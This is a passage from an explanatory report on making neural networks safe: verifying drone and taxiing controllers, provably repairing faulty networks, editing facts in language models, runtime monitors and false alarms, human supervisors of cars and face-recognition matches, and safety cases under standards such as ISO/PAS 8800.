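The 2026 competition included a step in this direction for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera. The verifier receives the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that vary the generated image. It has to prove that the steering command stays close to a simple linear formula. Engineers can then use the formula, with a margin for error, to calculate where the aircraft will go. The winner proved this for 59 of 60 regions of input values and found a counterexample in the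 other.

Another group of questions covers the complete control loop of a small drone that moves in two dimensions. One network controls the drone, and a second, called a Lyapunov function, assigns a number to each combination of position, angle and speed. If that number always falls as the drone moves, the drone must settle at its target, as a ball in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. The verifier has to prove this for a whole region of starting conditions. Two tools answered all 80 questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, and no other tool produced a proof.

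These are better specifications than local robustness because they describe what the machine does. They also avoid having to define a pedestrian, since the condition can be that the car never hits anything. But the combined network in the drone questions has only 275 adjustable numbers, and it receives the drone's exact state instead of camera images that it could misread. The drone's motion is also computed by a small network that only approximates real flight. If the real drone behaves differently, the proof doesn't apply, which is one reason to keep checking the proof's assumptions while the system runs.

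A similar proof for a car would need a model of how other people move. If the model left out pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, as Uber's design did, a verifier could prove the car safe even though the proof did not cover anyone who crossed where Elaine Herzberg did.

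## Can a faulty network be repaired without retraining it?

A verifier can find an input that a network gets wrong, but somebody still has to correct the network. Repair means changing a trained network to correct known errors while keeping the rest of its behaviour. Sotoudeh and Thakur set four aims for it in 2021:

- The repaired network gives the right output for every known error.
- It also gives the right output for similar inputs.
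- It behaves as before on inputs that are not similar.
- The repair is quick.

They measure success at the second aim by generalization, the accuracy gained on similar inputs not used in the repair. They measure failure at the third by drawdown, the accuracy lost on other inputs. If a network labelled 93.6% of ordinary photographs correctly before a repair and 88.3% afterwards, the drawdown is 5.3 percentage points.

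### Why more training can fail

A faulty network can be retrained on its original data plus the inputs it misclassified, but this takes days or weeks even for a small network like SqueezeNet, according to Sotoudeh and Thakur. The original data may also be confidential, lost, or deleted to comply with privacy rules. Retraining can change the network's behaviour on any input, so it may introduce new errors, and Sohn and colleagues point out that it may not remove the old ones.

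Fine-tuning takes less computation than retraining from scratch because it continues training from the existing weights, using only a small set of examples that includes the errors. But these examples cover little of what else the network has learned. If most of them are pictures of squirrels, for instance, training can reduce the loss by making "squirrel" a more likely answer for every picture.

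Fine-tuning also depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the weights. When a run fails, engineers can't tell whether to keep trying, because different settings might work.

### One weight, two effects

It would be better to calculate the smallest change that corrects the errors. ReLUs make this difficult, as the small network from the start of this report shows. Its output is B minus A, where node A outputs *x*, and node B is off, outputting zero, until *x* reaches 1 and then outputs *x* − 1.

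Doubling B's weight, so that it computes 2*x* − 1, makes B's output rise twice as fast and makes B switch on at 0.5 instead of 1. In a large network, changing one weight can switch many nodes on or off, and the output follows a different formula after each switch. Finding a repair is therefore NP-hard even within a single layer. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that an earlier method ran for days on an aircraft network and repaired only three inputs.

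Their solution is to make two copies of the network. One copy, the activation channel, keeps the original weights and determines only which nodes are on. The other, the value channel, uses those on and off states to calculate the output. Both copies start with the same weights, so at first they together give the same outputs as the original network.

The repair changes one layer of the value channel without switching any node on or off, so the output changes in exact proportion to the change in each weight. Finding the smallest repair is therefore a linear program, which means minimising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves such problems efficiently.

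### The smallest repair, worked out

The network outputs −0.5 for an input of 0.5, and −1 for an input of 1.5. Suppose that the first output must lie between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0. Let *a* be the change in A's weight, *b* the change in B's weight and *c* the change in the constant that B adds. B is off at 0.5 and on at 1.5, so the two conditions are:

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5*a* ≤ −0.8

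−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5*a* + 1.5*b* + *c* ≤ 0

The smallest repair here is the one with the lowest total of *a*, *b* and *c*, ignoring minus signs:

1. The first condition requires *a* to be between 0.6 and 1, so the smallest choice is 0.6.
2. With *a* = 0.6, the second condition becomes −0.2 ≤ −1.9 + 1.5*b* + *c* ≤ 0, so 1.5*b* + *c* must be at least 1.7.
3. A change in *b* moves the output 1.5 times as far as the same change in *c*. The cheapest choice is therefore *c* = 0 and *b* = 1.7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.133.

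The new outputs are −0.8 and −0.2, each just inside its range. This is the solution that Sotoudeh and Thakur give.

The same weights would not work in an ordinary network. Node B now computes about 2.133*x* − 1, which is 0.067 when *x* is 0.5, so an ordinary ReLU would switch on and raise the output to −0.733, outside the permitted range. The activation channel prevents this by keeping B off until *x* reaches 1.

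But B then switches on abruptly, so the repaired network's output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 as *x* passes 1. The original network's output had no jump. Both conditions still hold because neither concerns the output near *x* = 1. In a network that steers a vehicle, a jump like this could matter more than the original error.

The method can also repair a whole range of inputs. Between the points where nodes switch, the output follows a straight line, so if both ends of the line are acceptable, everything between them is too. If the output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every *x* from 0.5 to 1.5, the program needs to check only 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with 1 checked from both sides in case the output jumps there. Reducing A's weight by 0.2 gives outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, all within the limits.

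If the linear program has no solution, no change to that layer of the value channel can satisfy the specification. When fine-tuning fails, it doesn't show whether such a change exists.

### Photographs, fog and aircraft

Sotoudeh and Thakur first repaired their nine-category SqueezeNet, which had labelled 18.6% of the 752 hard photographs correctly. They measured drawdown on about 500 ordinary photographs.

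| Method | Hard photographs correct afterwards | Drawdown (percentage points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of the best layer | 100% | 5.3 | 8 minutes |
| Fine-tuning, 2 pictures at a time | 100% | 15.4 | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Fine-tuning, 16 pictures at a time | 100% | 13.4 | 2 hours 33 minutes |
| Fine-tuning one layer, stopped early | 18% to 19% | −0.4 | 2 to 3 minutes |

The repair clearly did less damage than fine-tuning that corrected all the errors, but the eight-minute figure understates the time needed. It covers only the layer that turned out best, which engineers couldn't identify in advance. Trying all ten layers in turn took 4 hours 10 minutes, longer than either full fine-tuning run. Seven layers could be repaired, two could not, and the program ran out of time on the other.

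This experiment did not test the second aim, generalization, because the hard photographs have no common feature and so there was no set of similar pictures to measure it on. The repaired network is certain to label these 752 photographs correctly, but it might do no better than before on a new photograph of a fox squirrel.

The experiment with foggy digits does test generalization. For each of 100 digits, the specification covered every blend between a clear picture and a foggy one, and required the same label throughout. The table shows how the network then performed on 10,000 other foggy digits.

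| Method | Foggy digits correct | Drawdown on clear digits (percentage points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 19.5% | | |
| Repair of layer 2 | 62.4% | 2.4 | 11 minutes |
| Repair of layer 3 | 65.5% | 5.9 | 18 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 57.2% | 31.4 | 3 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 79.5% | 3.2 | 2 seconds |

With the lower learning rate, fine-tuning beat the repair of layer 3 on all three measures. Sotoudeh and Thakur emphasise how unreliable fine-tuning is, with some reason. At the higher rate, a run with 50 digits instead of 100 never finished and lowered the network's accuracy on clear digits by 85 points. But an engineer can try several learning rates in a few seconds and keep the best result, so this experiment is a weak argument for repair if the goal is only to read more foggy digits.

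Unlike repair, fine-tuning provides no proof that the network reads each of the 100 digits correctly at every level of fog in the specification. The repair's proof covers only those digits, and even after the better repair the network misread more than a third of the others.

The third experiment concerned one of the aircraft collision avoidance networks, which broke a rule about the advice it may give when two aircraft are far apart in height. The rule covers a region with five dimensions, one for each input. The program could find the switching points of such a network in at most two dimensions, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired the network on ten flat slices through the region, which took 21 seconds.

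The network now satisfied the rule at every point on the ten slices. It also gave acceptable advice for 5,176 (94.69%) of 5,466 other inputs on which it had violated the rule, and still handled all 5,466 inputs in the drawdown test correctly. Fine-tuning corrected slightly more of the other violations, 5,250, but introduced errors on 650 inputs that the network had previously got right. It also ran out of time after 78 minutes without correcting all the examples it was given.

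This is the best of the three results, and it comes from the network with the clearest specification. Still, 290 known violations remained, so the repaired network did not satisfy the full rule. The repair caused no drawdown on the sampled inputs, but it may have changed the advice on others.

### Keeping the network's original structure

A two-channel network needs special software and roughly doubles the calculation. Thakur's group later removed these drawbacks in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023). Their tool, APRNN, adds conditions to the linear program so that each ReLU keeps its original on or off state for the inputs being repaired. It changes the weights of one layer and can also change the constants in that layer and later ones.

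The small network can also be repaired this way, by raising B's weight by about 0.733 and subtracting 0.3 from the final output. At an input of 0.5, B computes 1.733 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.133, so it stays off without a second channel, and the output is −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8. At an input of 1.5, the output is 1.6 − 1.5 − 0.3 = −0.2. Both conditions hold, and the output no longer jumps at 1.

The extra conditions exclude some repairs that would have worked, so if APRNN finds no repair, one may still exist. In return, APRNN can repair much larger image classifiers, including VGG19 and ResNet152. Tao and colleagues report that it was faster than the two-channel method and generalised better.

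### Searching, splitting and imitating

Other researchers gave up the guarantee or obtained it differently. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (2025) cites more than a dozen repair tools. Arachne, the tool that Sohn and colleagues built in 2019, searches for better weights by trial and error:

1. It calculates two figures for each weight leading into the last layer: how strongly the loss on the misclassified inputs depends on the weight, and how much the weight contributes to the output.
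2. It selects the weights that no other weight beats on both figures.
3. It creates many sets of new values for those weights. It scores each set by how many errors it fixes and how many correct answers it preserves, then moves all the sets towards the best ones found so far.

Arachne reduced the most frequent type of error in a CIFAR-10 classifier by 27.5%. It is not guaranteed to fix a particular error, and Sohn and colleagues present it as a way to patch a network until it can be properly retrained.

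*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses a verifier to guide the repair. If the verifier can't prove a rule for a region of inputs, the program cuts the region in half and checks each half. When it can't divide a part any further, it takes an input that breaks the rule, finds the neuron most responsible and adjusts that neuron's output. It repeats this until the verifier proves the rule for that part or the attempt fails. The repaired system consists of the original network, corrected copies of it, and a gate that sends each input to the right one.

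The method succeeded in 98.46% of repairs to aircraft networks, 94.77% to digit classifiers and 96.67% to CIFAR-10 classifiers. The repaired networks agreed with the originals on 97.51% of inputs. Each successful repair is proven to satisfy the rule throughout the region, which is a stronger guarantee than the ten slices provided. For the image classifiers, however, the rule was only local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given image should not change its label.

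*Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents BIRDNN, a tool that uses a network's own correct outputs to guide its repair. BIRDNN can replace each wrong output with the average of the nearest correct ones, then retrain the network. Alternatively, it can find the neurons whose outputs differ most between correct and incorrect cases, then search for better weights for those neurons alone.

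The second approach repaired three aircraft networks in about 16 seconds each, compared with 198 to 370 seconds for an earlier search-based tool. It corrected all the sampled violations with no measured loss of accuracy on inputs the networks already handled correctly. But BIRDNN only checks samples and doesn't prove that a network always follows the rule. Even if 10,000 independent samples contain no violation, the true violation rate could be as high as about 0.03% (at 95% confidence).

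Liang and colleagues describe this kind of assurance as "probably approximated correct" and give a formula for it. Suppose a network handled 90% of sampled inputs correctly before the repair, and the repair breaks 1% of those and fixes 95% of the rest. The repaired network is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 98.6%. That would be good for a photo album, but not enough for an aircraft system that must never give certain advice.

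### Larger image networks and their side effects

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process the relationships between them. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur found that they could repair these networks by changing only the last layer, with little loss of accuracy on other images. The same approach worked poorly on other kinds of image classifier.

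A linear program for the whole last layer ran out of memory with more than 700 pictures, so most of the layer was left out. If the pictures to be corrected belong to ten categories, only the weights for those ten need to change, provided that the correct category's new score is also higher than the unchanged scores of all the other categories. For a network with 768 inputs to its last layer and 1,000 categories, this reduces the number of unknowns from 769,000 to 7,690.

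The repair tool PRoViT corrected a network's errors on 2,000 pictures in 1,423 seconds (about 24 minutes), with a drawdown of 0.12%. This is far better than the SqueezeNet result, and the network was much larger. In another experiment, fine-tuning the last layer until the network classified every picture correctly improved accuracy on similar pictures by up to 54.33 points, compared with 36.18 for fine-tuning the whole network. So fine-tuning can also work well when engineers restrict it to the right layer.

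Search-based repair can also fix errors in transformers, but with more side effects. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) selects 472 weights suspected of causing errors in a vision transformer, 0.01% of those in the part it repairs, and searches for better values. The tests covered 18 groups of errors from two public picture collections, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On new pictures, RepTran fixed 74.7% of the targeted errors on average, while Arachne, adapted to the same network, fixed 17.1%. RepTran broke 1.5% of previously correct answers on average and 5.7% at worst, while Arachne broke 0.2% on average.

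Ishimoto and colleagues call this trade-off reasonable, but the percentages refer to totals of very different sizes. The table converts two of their results into approximate numbers of pictures.

| Targeted error | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| The most common confusion between two CIFAR-100 categories | 20 of 21 | 82 of 9,118 |
| Missed pictures of one Tiny-ImageNet category | 12 of 13 | 490 of 8,634 |

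The same calculation shows that RepTran broke more correct answers than it fixed targeted errors in all 18 tests. It may have corrected some other errors by chance, so overall accuracy may have fallen by less than these figures suggest. The repair could still be worthwhile if the targeted error is dangerous and the new ones are harmless, such as confusing two kinds of flower. Engineers would have to check which correct answers were lost, because the break rate doesn't show this.

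*Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) describes an agent that examines a vision network without being told whether it is faulty, and edits the weights if it finds a fault. The results include healthy networks that the agent correctly left alone, and faulty ones with repair scores from 0.71 to 1.00. The faults have labels such as "SWAP" and "BNRESET", which suggest that the networks worked before they were damaged. Undoing damage is probably easier than correcting a network that never learned the right answer.

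### Editing language models

Chatbots are also built from transformers, and researchers have developed ways to change a single fact stored in a chatbot. An engineer supplies a prompt, such as "The capital of Australia is", and the new answer. Ishimoto and colleagues describe two well-known methods. MEND trains additional networks that convert an ordinary fine-tuning step into a more targeted change to the weights. ROME finds a layer that matters for the fact and writes the new answer directly into it.

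ROME treats the layer as a kind of lookup table, in which a list of numbers representing the subject, called the key, retrieves another list representing the fact. A simplified version of the edit shows how side effects can arise. Suppose the key for Australia is (1, 0), and the edit adds a correction to the layer's output in proportion to how well a subject's key matches Australia's. Australia gets the full correction, and a subject with the key (0, 1) gets none, because 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. But a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the correction, which might be enough to change the network's answer about that subject.

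Editing methods try to limit such effects. Researchers also check whether an edit still works when they rephrase the prompt, but this doesn't show that the model's other answers are intact. Nawas and colleagues knew of no method for editing transformers with a proof of correctness.

Editing also solves a narrower problem than repair. ROME needs a fact with a subject and a known answer, while a repair starts from a group of errors and has to correct new examples of the same kind. *WARP* (2026) brings guaranteed repair to language networks that sort text into categories, but not to those that write it. It changes a layer before the final one, using a linear approximation of the effect on the output. Its conditions require the change to correct the errors and keep existing correct answers correct.

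Most of these tools were tested on public image datasets or on the aircraft networks. Ishimoto and colleagues mention self-driving cars as a reason for their work, but they did not repair a network from a car in use or a police face search, and neither did Sotoudeh and Thakur or Nawas and colleagues. Before installing such a repair, a carmaker would have to test the whole perception system again, because even a 0.12% drawdown in accuracy could include new errors on pictures of pedestrians.

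## What protects people when the network still makes mistakes?

Tests miss some errors, a proof covers only what someone specified, and a repair can make correct answers wrong. Anyone who puts a network in charge of something dangerous therefore has to assume it will sometimes be wrong, and design the rest of the system so that a wrong output does not hurt anybody. One way is to run a monitor, software that works beside the network and raises an alarm when the output looks unreliable. The alarm is useful only if a simpler controller or a person can take over.

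### Recognising an unfamiliar input

The network's own confidence is a poor alarm, since it can be high when the label is wrong. When a detector misses an object, there may be no score to check at all, as *TRIM* (2026) points out. Many monitors examine the numbers inside the network instead. One method, which *TRIM* describes as giving a strong signal of unfamiliar inputs, works as follows:

1. Run the training pictures through the network and record the outputs of one layer.
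2. Calculate the average outputs for each category, *μ*_c, and a table, Σ, of how much the outputs vary around those averages and which ones vary together.
3. For a new picture, record the same layer's outputs, *z*, and measure how far they are from each category's average.
4. Raise an alarm if even the nearest category is further away than a chosen threshold.

The formula for the squared distance is:

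*D*² = min over *c* of (*z* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to a departure from the average in an output that varied little during training. Suppose a layer has two outputs that vary independently, with variances of 1 and 0.25. Their average values are (4, 1) for cars and (1, 4) for trucks.

| Outputs for the new picture | *D*² from cars | *D*² from trucks | Smallest |
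|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | 2² ÷ 1 + 0 = 4 | 5² ÷ 1 + 3² ÷ 0.25 = 61 | 4 |
| (4, 3) | 0 + 2² ÷ 0.25 = 16 | 3² ÷ 1 + 1² ÷ 0.25 = 13 | 13 |

Both pictures are two units from the average car, but cars in the training set were rarely that far from the average in the second output. If the outputs follow a bell curve, a threshold of 9.2 triggers an alarm for about 1% of familiar pictures. It also triggers one for the picture at (4, 3).

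The network can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and still mislabel a familiar one. *TRIM* reports that in detectors that use lidar, early layers reveal more than the last one because they keep more spatial detail. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses cases in which the detector's internal numbers look normal although it has missed a person. Its monitor also uses a large general-purpose model, and it learns directly from examples labelled by whether the detector missed a person.

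Other monitors check whether the output makes sense over time. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a test in which glare made a network miss a clearly visible pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian who had been close to the car vanished from the output without leaving the monitored area. A rule like this relies on the fact that people don't disappear, so it can be written without defining what a pedestrian looks like in pixels.

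### Handing over to something simpler

The fallback can be a controller with so few rules that engineers can check all of them, such as one that only brakes. The monitor has to hand over while braking can still work. For a car at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and a deceleration *a*, the last safe distance from an obstacle is:

*d* = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

At 20 m/s, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the stopping distance is 10 + 28.6 = 38.6 m. The network can control the car without restriction until the obstacle is about 39 m away, and then the simple controller takes over and brakes.

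This arrangement fails if the fallback gets its distances from the network that missed the obstacle. The fallback needs another source, such as a radar with its own software, though *TRIM* notes that extra sensors used only for monitoring may cost too much in production cars. Volvo's factory braking, which Uber's system switched off, was roughly this sort of fallback. The fallback's action must also suit the situation. Cruise's taxi dragged a pedestrian while carrying out a routine manoeuvre, pulling over after a collision.

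### Why false alarms outnumber real ones

In *Taming Silent Failures*, the monitor detected 93.5% of the network's failures in difficult scenarios and missed two, which implies 31 failures in total. With so few failures, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. The monitor gave no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3%.

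*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a monitor for robots controlled by neural networks. In one set of simulated tasks, it flagged 94.1% of failed attempts and gave false alarms on 8.2% of successful ones. During deployment, it adjusted its alarm threshold only after successful attempts. When the researchers let it adjust after every attempt, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but it flagged only 29.4% of failures. False alarms rose to between 19% and 37% of successful attempts when several conditions changed at once, and such changes are a main reason for having a monitor. Alarms also have to come early, but in another set of tasks, only 48% of failed attempts triggered one in less time than the quickest successful attempt took.

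A monitor checks its score again and again, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which concerns language models, therefore defines the false alarm risk over a whole sequence:

*R*(*λ*) = P(*s*ₜ < *λ* at some step *t*, given that the sequence is safe)

Here *s*ₜ is the safety score at step *t* and *λ* is the threshold. If each independent check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 1,000 checks is 63%, by the same calculation as for a face search.

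As with live face recognition alerts, most of the monitor's alarms are false if dangerous errors are rare enough. Suppose cars make 100,000 trips, the perception system makes a dangerous error on ten of them, and the monitor catches 94.1% of those errors.

| False alarm rate per trip | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2% | 8,199 | 9.4 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.4 | 8.6% |
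| 0.01% | 10 | 9.4 | 48% |

If every alarm made the car brake hard, false alarms would cause crashes. Uber suppressed emergency braking for one second because of this worry. A designer can make the response gentler, for example by slowing the car at the first alarm and braking hard only if the alarm persists. A designer can also send the alarm to a person.

### Drivers who watch a machine

A human supervisor could be a safeguard, because people can recognise a stopped truck without special training. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) tested this safeguard with 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. In the main test, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation would not avoid.

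*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports that 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into an object they were looking at, even though reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They had apparently expected the car to deal with the object, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Requiring hands on the wheel did not make drivers steer earlier. The other 55 drivers avoided the object, so supervision prevented most of the crashes, but it failed too often to make frequent errors acceptable.

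Keeping drivers' attention is even harder on public roads. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied drivers over a month. CarSifu's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* reported that the 29 volunteers who drove Volvos were distracted for 30% of the time they used the cars' driver assistance. They were much more likely to check a phone or eat with it on than when they drove unassisted.

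In the other study, 14 people who had never used such a system drove a Tesla with Autopilot for more than 12,000 miles. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles, and usually responded within three seconds by nudging the wheel. IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology* reports that the number of warnings rose from week to week while the number that escalated fell. The rise in first warnings suggests that drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road, so the fall in escalations may not mean that the warnings worked, though a manufacturer could present it as proof that they did. David Harkey, the institute's president, said in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that drivers learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

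However, *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, which is based on interviews with Tesla owners, cites an on-road study that found no substantial difference in attention between manual and assisted driving. But the owners described becoming complacent with Autopilot, and mentioned working on a laptop and going 44 miles without looking up. They did not describe this with the test version of FSD. One likely reason is that FSD made mistakes often enough to keep them alert, which would fit the research that the NTSB reviewed after the Tempe crash. If so, drivers could become less attentive as the software improves.

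Driver assistance may be safer if it stays on when the driver makes small steering corrections. Owners of cars that allow this were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, though the study didn't record how they drove. Cameras that follow the driver's eyes are better than sensors in the wheel at detecting someone looking at a phone. But they can't tell whether a driver looking at a hazard expects the car to brake, so the extra alerts in Tesla's 2023 recall could solve only part of the problem.

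### People who check a face match

An officer reviewing a face recognition result has more time than a driver, but matching faces is harder than it looks. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them, and they were no more accurate than students. Some officers did very well, but neither experience nor training explained the differences between officers.

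Seeing a machine's answer both helps and hurts people's judgment of faces. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 people judge 78 pairs of faces, each shown for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and could then change their own. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

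The system's advice raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but the system would have been more accurate on its own. Most of the gap came from participants who kept a wrong answer when the system's was right.

The human check is meant to catch the system's errors. The system was wrong about six of the 78 pairs, and participants made 774 judgements on those six. In 138 of them, people gave up a correct answer and adopted the system's wrong one. The figures Hua and colleagues report imply that only about a fifth to two-fifths of the 774 final answers were right. These pairs were difficult, because the researchers had created the errors by reversing the system's answer where it was least certain. But real errors also tend to involve difficult pairs, because an innocent person on a candidate list usually resembles the culprit.

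Other experiments also found that people tended to go along with the label. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested 376 volunteers, most of whom saw pairs of faces already labelled "same" or "different". Volunteers took two different people for the same person 25% of the time after the label "same", 17% after "different" and 19% with no label. It made no difference whether they believed the label came from a computer or a person. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) found that wrong labels reduced accuracy in all three of its experiments.

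Those tests used pairs, but police usually choose from a list. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) gave 149 people two mock searches. Each search included a picture from a real investigation and three similar-looking candidates who were presumably innocent, so the right answer was always "none of them".

| Information attached at random | People who picked someone | How their picks were divided |
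|---|---|---|
| Similarity score of 98, 90 or 84 | 74% | 34.5%, 31.8% and 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes, in prison at the time, or former coast guard | 57% | 51.2%, 26.2% and 22.6% |

Participants thought a face with a high score looked more like the culprit's, but the score did not affect whom they picked. A criminal record made a candidate about twice as likely to be chosen. The two searches also used men of different races, so the comparison between scores and records is uncertain. Most participants did badly on a test of how closely they had read the details, and none were police officers. But Stewart and Kukucka cite a government finding that untrained users had run nearly 60,000 searches at seven US agencies.

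Researchers disagree about whether the reviewer should see the system's similarity score. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, used 160 pairs of faces, of which 16 showed different people, and a real system that got all of them right. People who saw its scores were as accurate as people who saw only "match" or "mismatch", but those who saw only the labels leaned further towards "match" and became overconfident about the pairs that were difficult for the system. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend showing the score, while Stewart and Kukucka would hide it, at least until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Revealing the score after that point would meet both concerns, because any change of mind would be on file.

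A human check works better when the person is skilled and judges independently. Trained facial examiners reliably outperform novices, and Hua and colleagues cite research in which statistically combining separate human and machine judgements gave better results than using either alone. At Kenwood High School, reviewers rejected the false gun alert within two minutes. For a police face recognition search, a different kind of evidence, which Detroit's rules require, is a better check than a second look at the face.

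### Arguing that the whole system is safe

A company with a network, a monitor and a human supervisor still has to show that together they make the risk acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument that they do. It starts with a claim, such as "the car will not hit pedestrians on these roads more often than a stated rate", and divides it into smaller claims about detection, the monitor, the brakes and the supervisor. The company has to support each smaller claim with evidence and state the assumptions behind the argument.

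The assumption that human and system errors are independent needs particular care. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, people working alone were wrong about 34.7% of pairs, and the system was wrong about 7.7%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong about 0.347 × 0.077 = 2.7% of pairs. In fact, people checking the system's answers left its error uncorrected on about 5% to 6% of pairs. A safety case that multiplied the two error rates would therefore have understated this risk by about half.

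Several standards for road vehicles cover parts of the argument:

| Standard | Subject | What it requires or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A safety case; it does not mention deep neural networks |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned | A search for situations the design handles badly; it does not mention deep neural networks either |
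| UL 4600 | Vehicles that drive themselves | Rigorous justification of safety claims, including on adversarial inputs and unpredictable behaviour of networks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the AI, control of its data, tests of robustness, and an assurance argument |

Zhang and Li explain that a safety case under ISO 26262 must be an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence from development shows the product meets them. That approach is better suited to faults such as a broken wire than to a working camera whose software fails to recognise a truck. ISO 21448 covers the second problem, which federal investigators described after Joshua Brown's death. Engineers who follow it look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, such as glare or an unusual vehicle, and try to reduce the number they don't know about. For a network,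 that requires evidence from varied tests as well as an average accuracy.

UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 deal with neural networks directly, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026). ISO/PAS 8800 recommends redundancy and adding varied training data. Engineers who follow it begin the assurance argument and write the AI's safety requirements before they collect data and train the network. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what those requirements should draw on, including weaknesses discovered after release and a definition of the possible inputs. A team that wrote such a definition would have to decide explicitly whether it includes people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

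Critics say that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out the hardest step, which is turning the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI. The standard assumes that someone has already done this, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out. Suppose the limit is one pedestrian death per 100 million miles, and a car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 miles. Then at most one in 100,000 of these encounters may end in death. But a detector's test score counts errors per image, so it doesn't show how often the detector makes errors on many images in a row, which is when they are dangerous. The standards are also incomplete for language models in cars, according to *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), which examines how quickly these models reply and whether their behaviour fits human values.

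It is uncertain how far the crashes influenced these standards. UL 4600 appeared in 2020, the full version of ISO 21448 in 2022 and ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024, all after the deaths of Brown and Elaine Herzberg. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) explains ISO/PAS 8800 more generally, as a response to older standards that did not address the risks particular to AI. Zhang and Li mention the Uber and Tesla crashes, but as a reason for reviewing research on testing and verification.

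### Can these safeguards become paperwork?

A company usually writes its own safety case and chooses the evidence in it. It can write hundreds of pages on how it trained its supervisors without measuring whether they watch the road. Human checks can become a formality too. A driver can satisfy the steering wheel sensor by nudging the wheel, and a supervising officer can satisfy a police policy by signing off, even if neither has looked at anything.

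Defenders of safety cases can reply that a written argument at least gives outsiders something to challenge. A company can easily assume that the operator will intervene without ever saying so. Once the company writes that assumption down, an assessor can ask for evidence, and Uber's own cameras had recorded evidence against it. This reply is convincing only if someone independent reads the document and has the power to stop the project.

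Safety evidence must also be collected after release. New conditions can arise in a network's second year of use, and its supervisors may be much less attentive by then than in their first week. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* criticises AMLAS, a published method for building safety cases for machine learning, for concentrating on development.

Regular tests with known answers would make it harder for a check to become a formality. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding people who could not have committed the crime, such as someone who had already died, to a face recognition candidate list. If a reviewer picks one of them, the department knows that the check has failed. A company testing cars could stage harmless hazards on a closed track and record how many its operators miss, or feed a monitor recordings of known network failures. These tests cost money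 and sometimes embarrass the people who run them, but repeating them measures how often the safeguard itself fails, which can't be learned from a signature alone.
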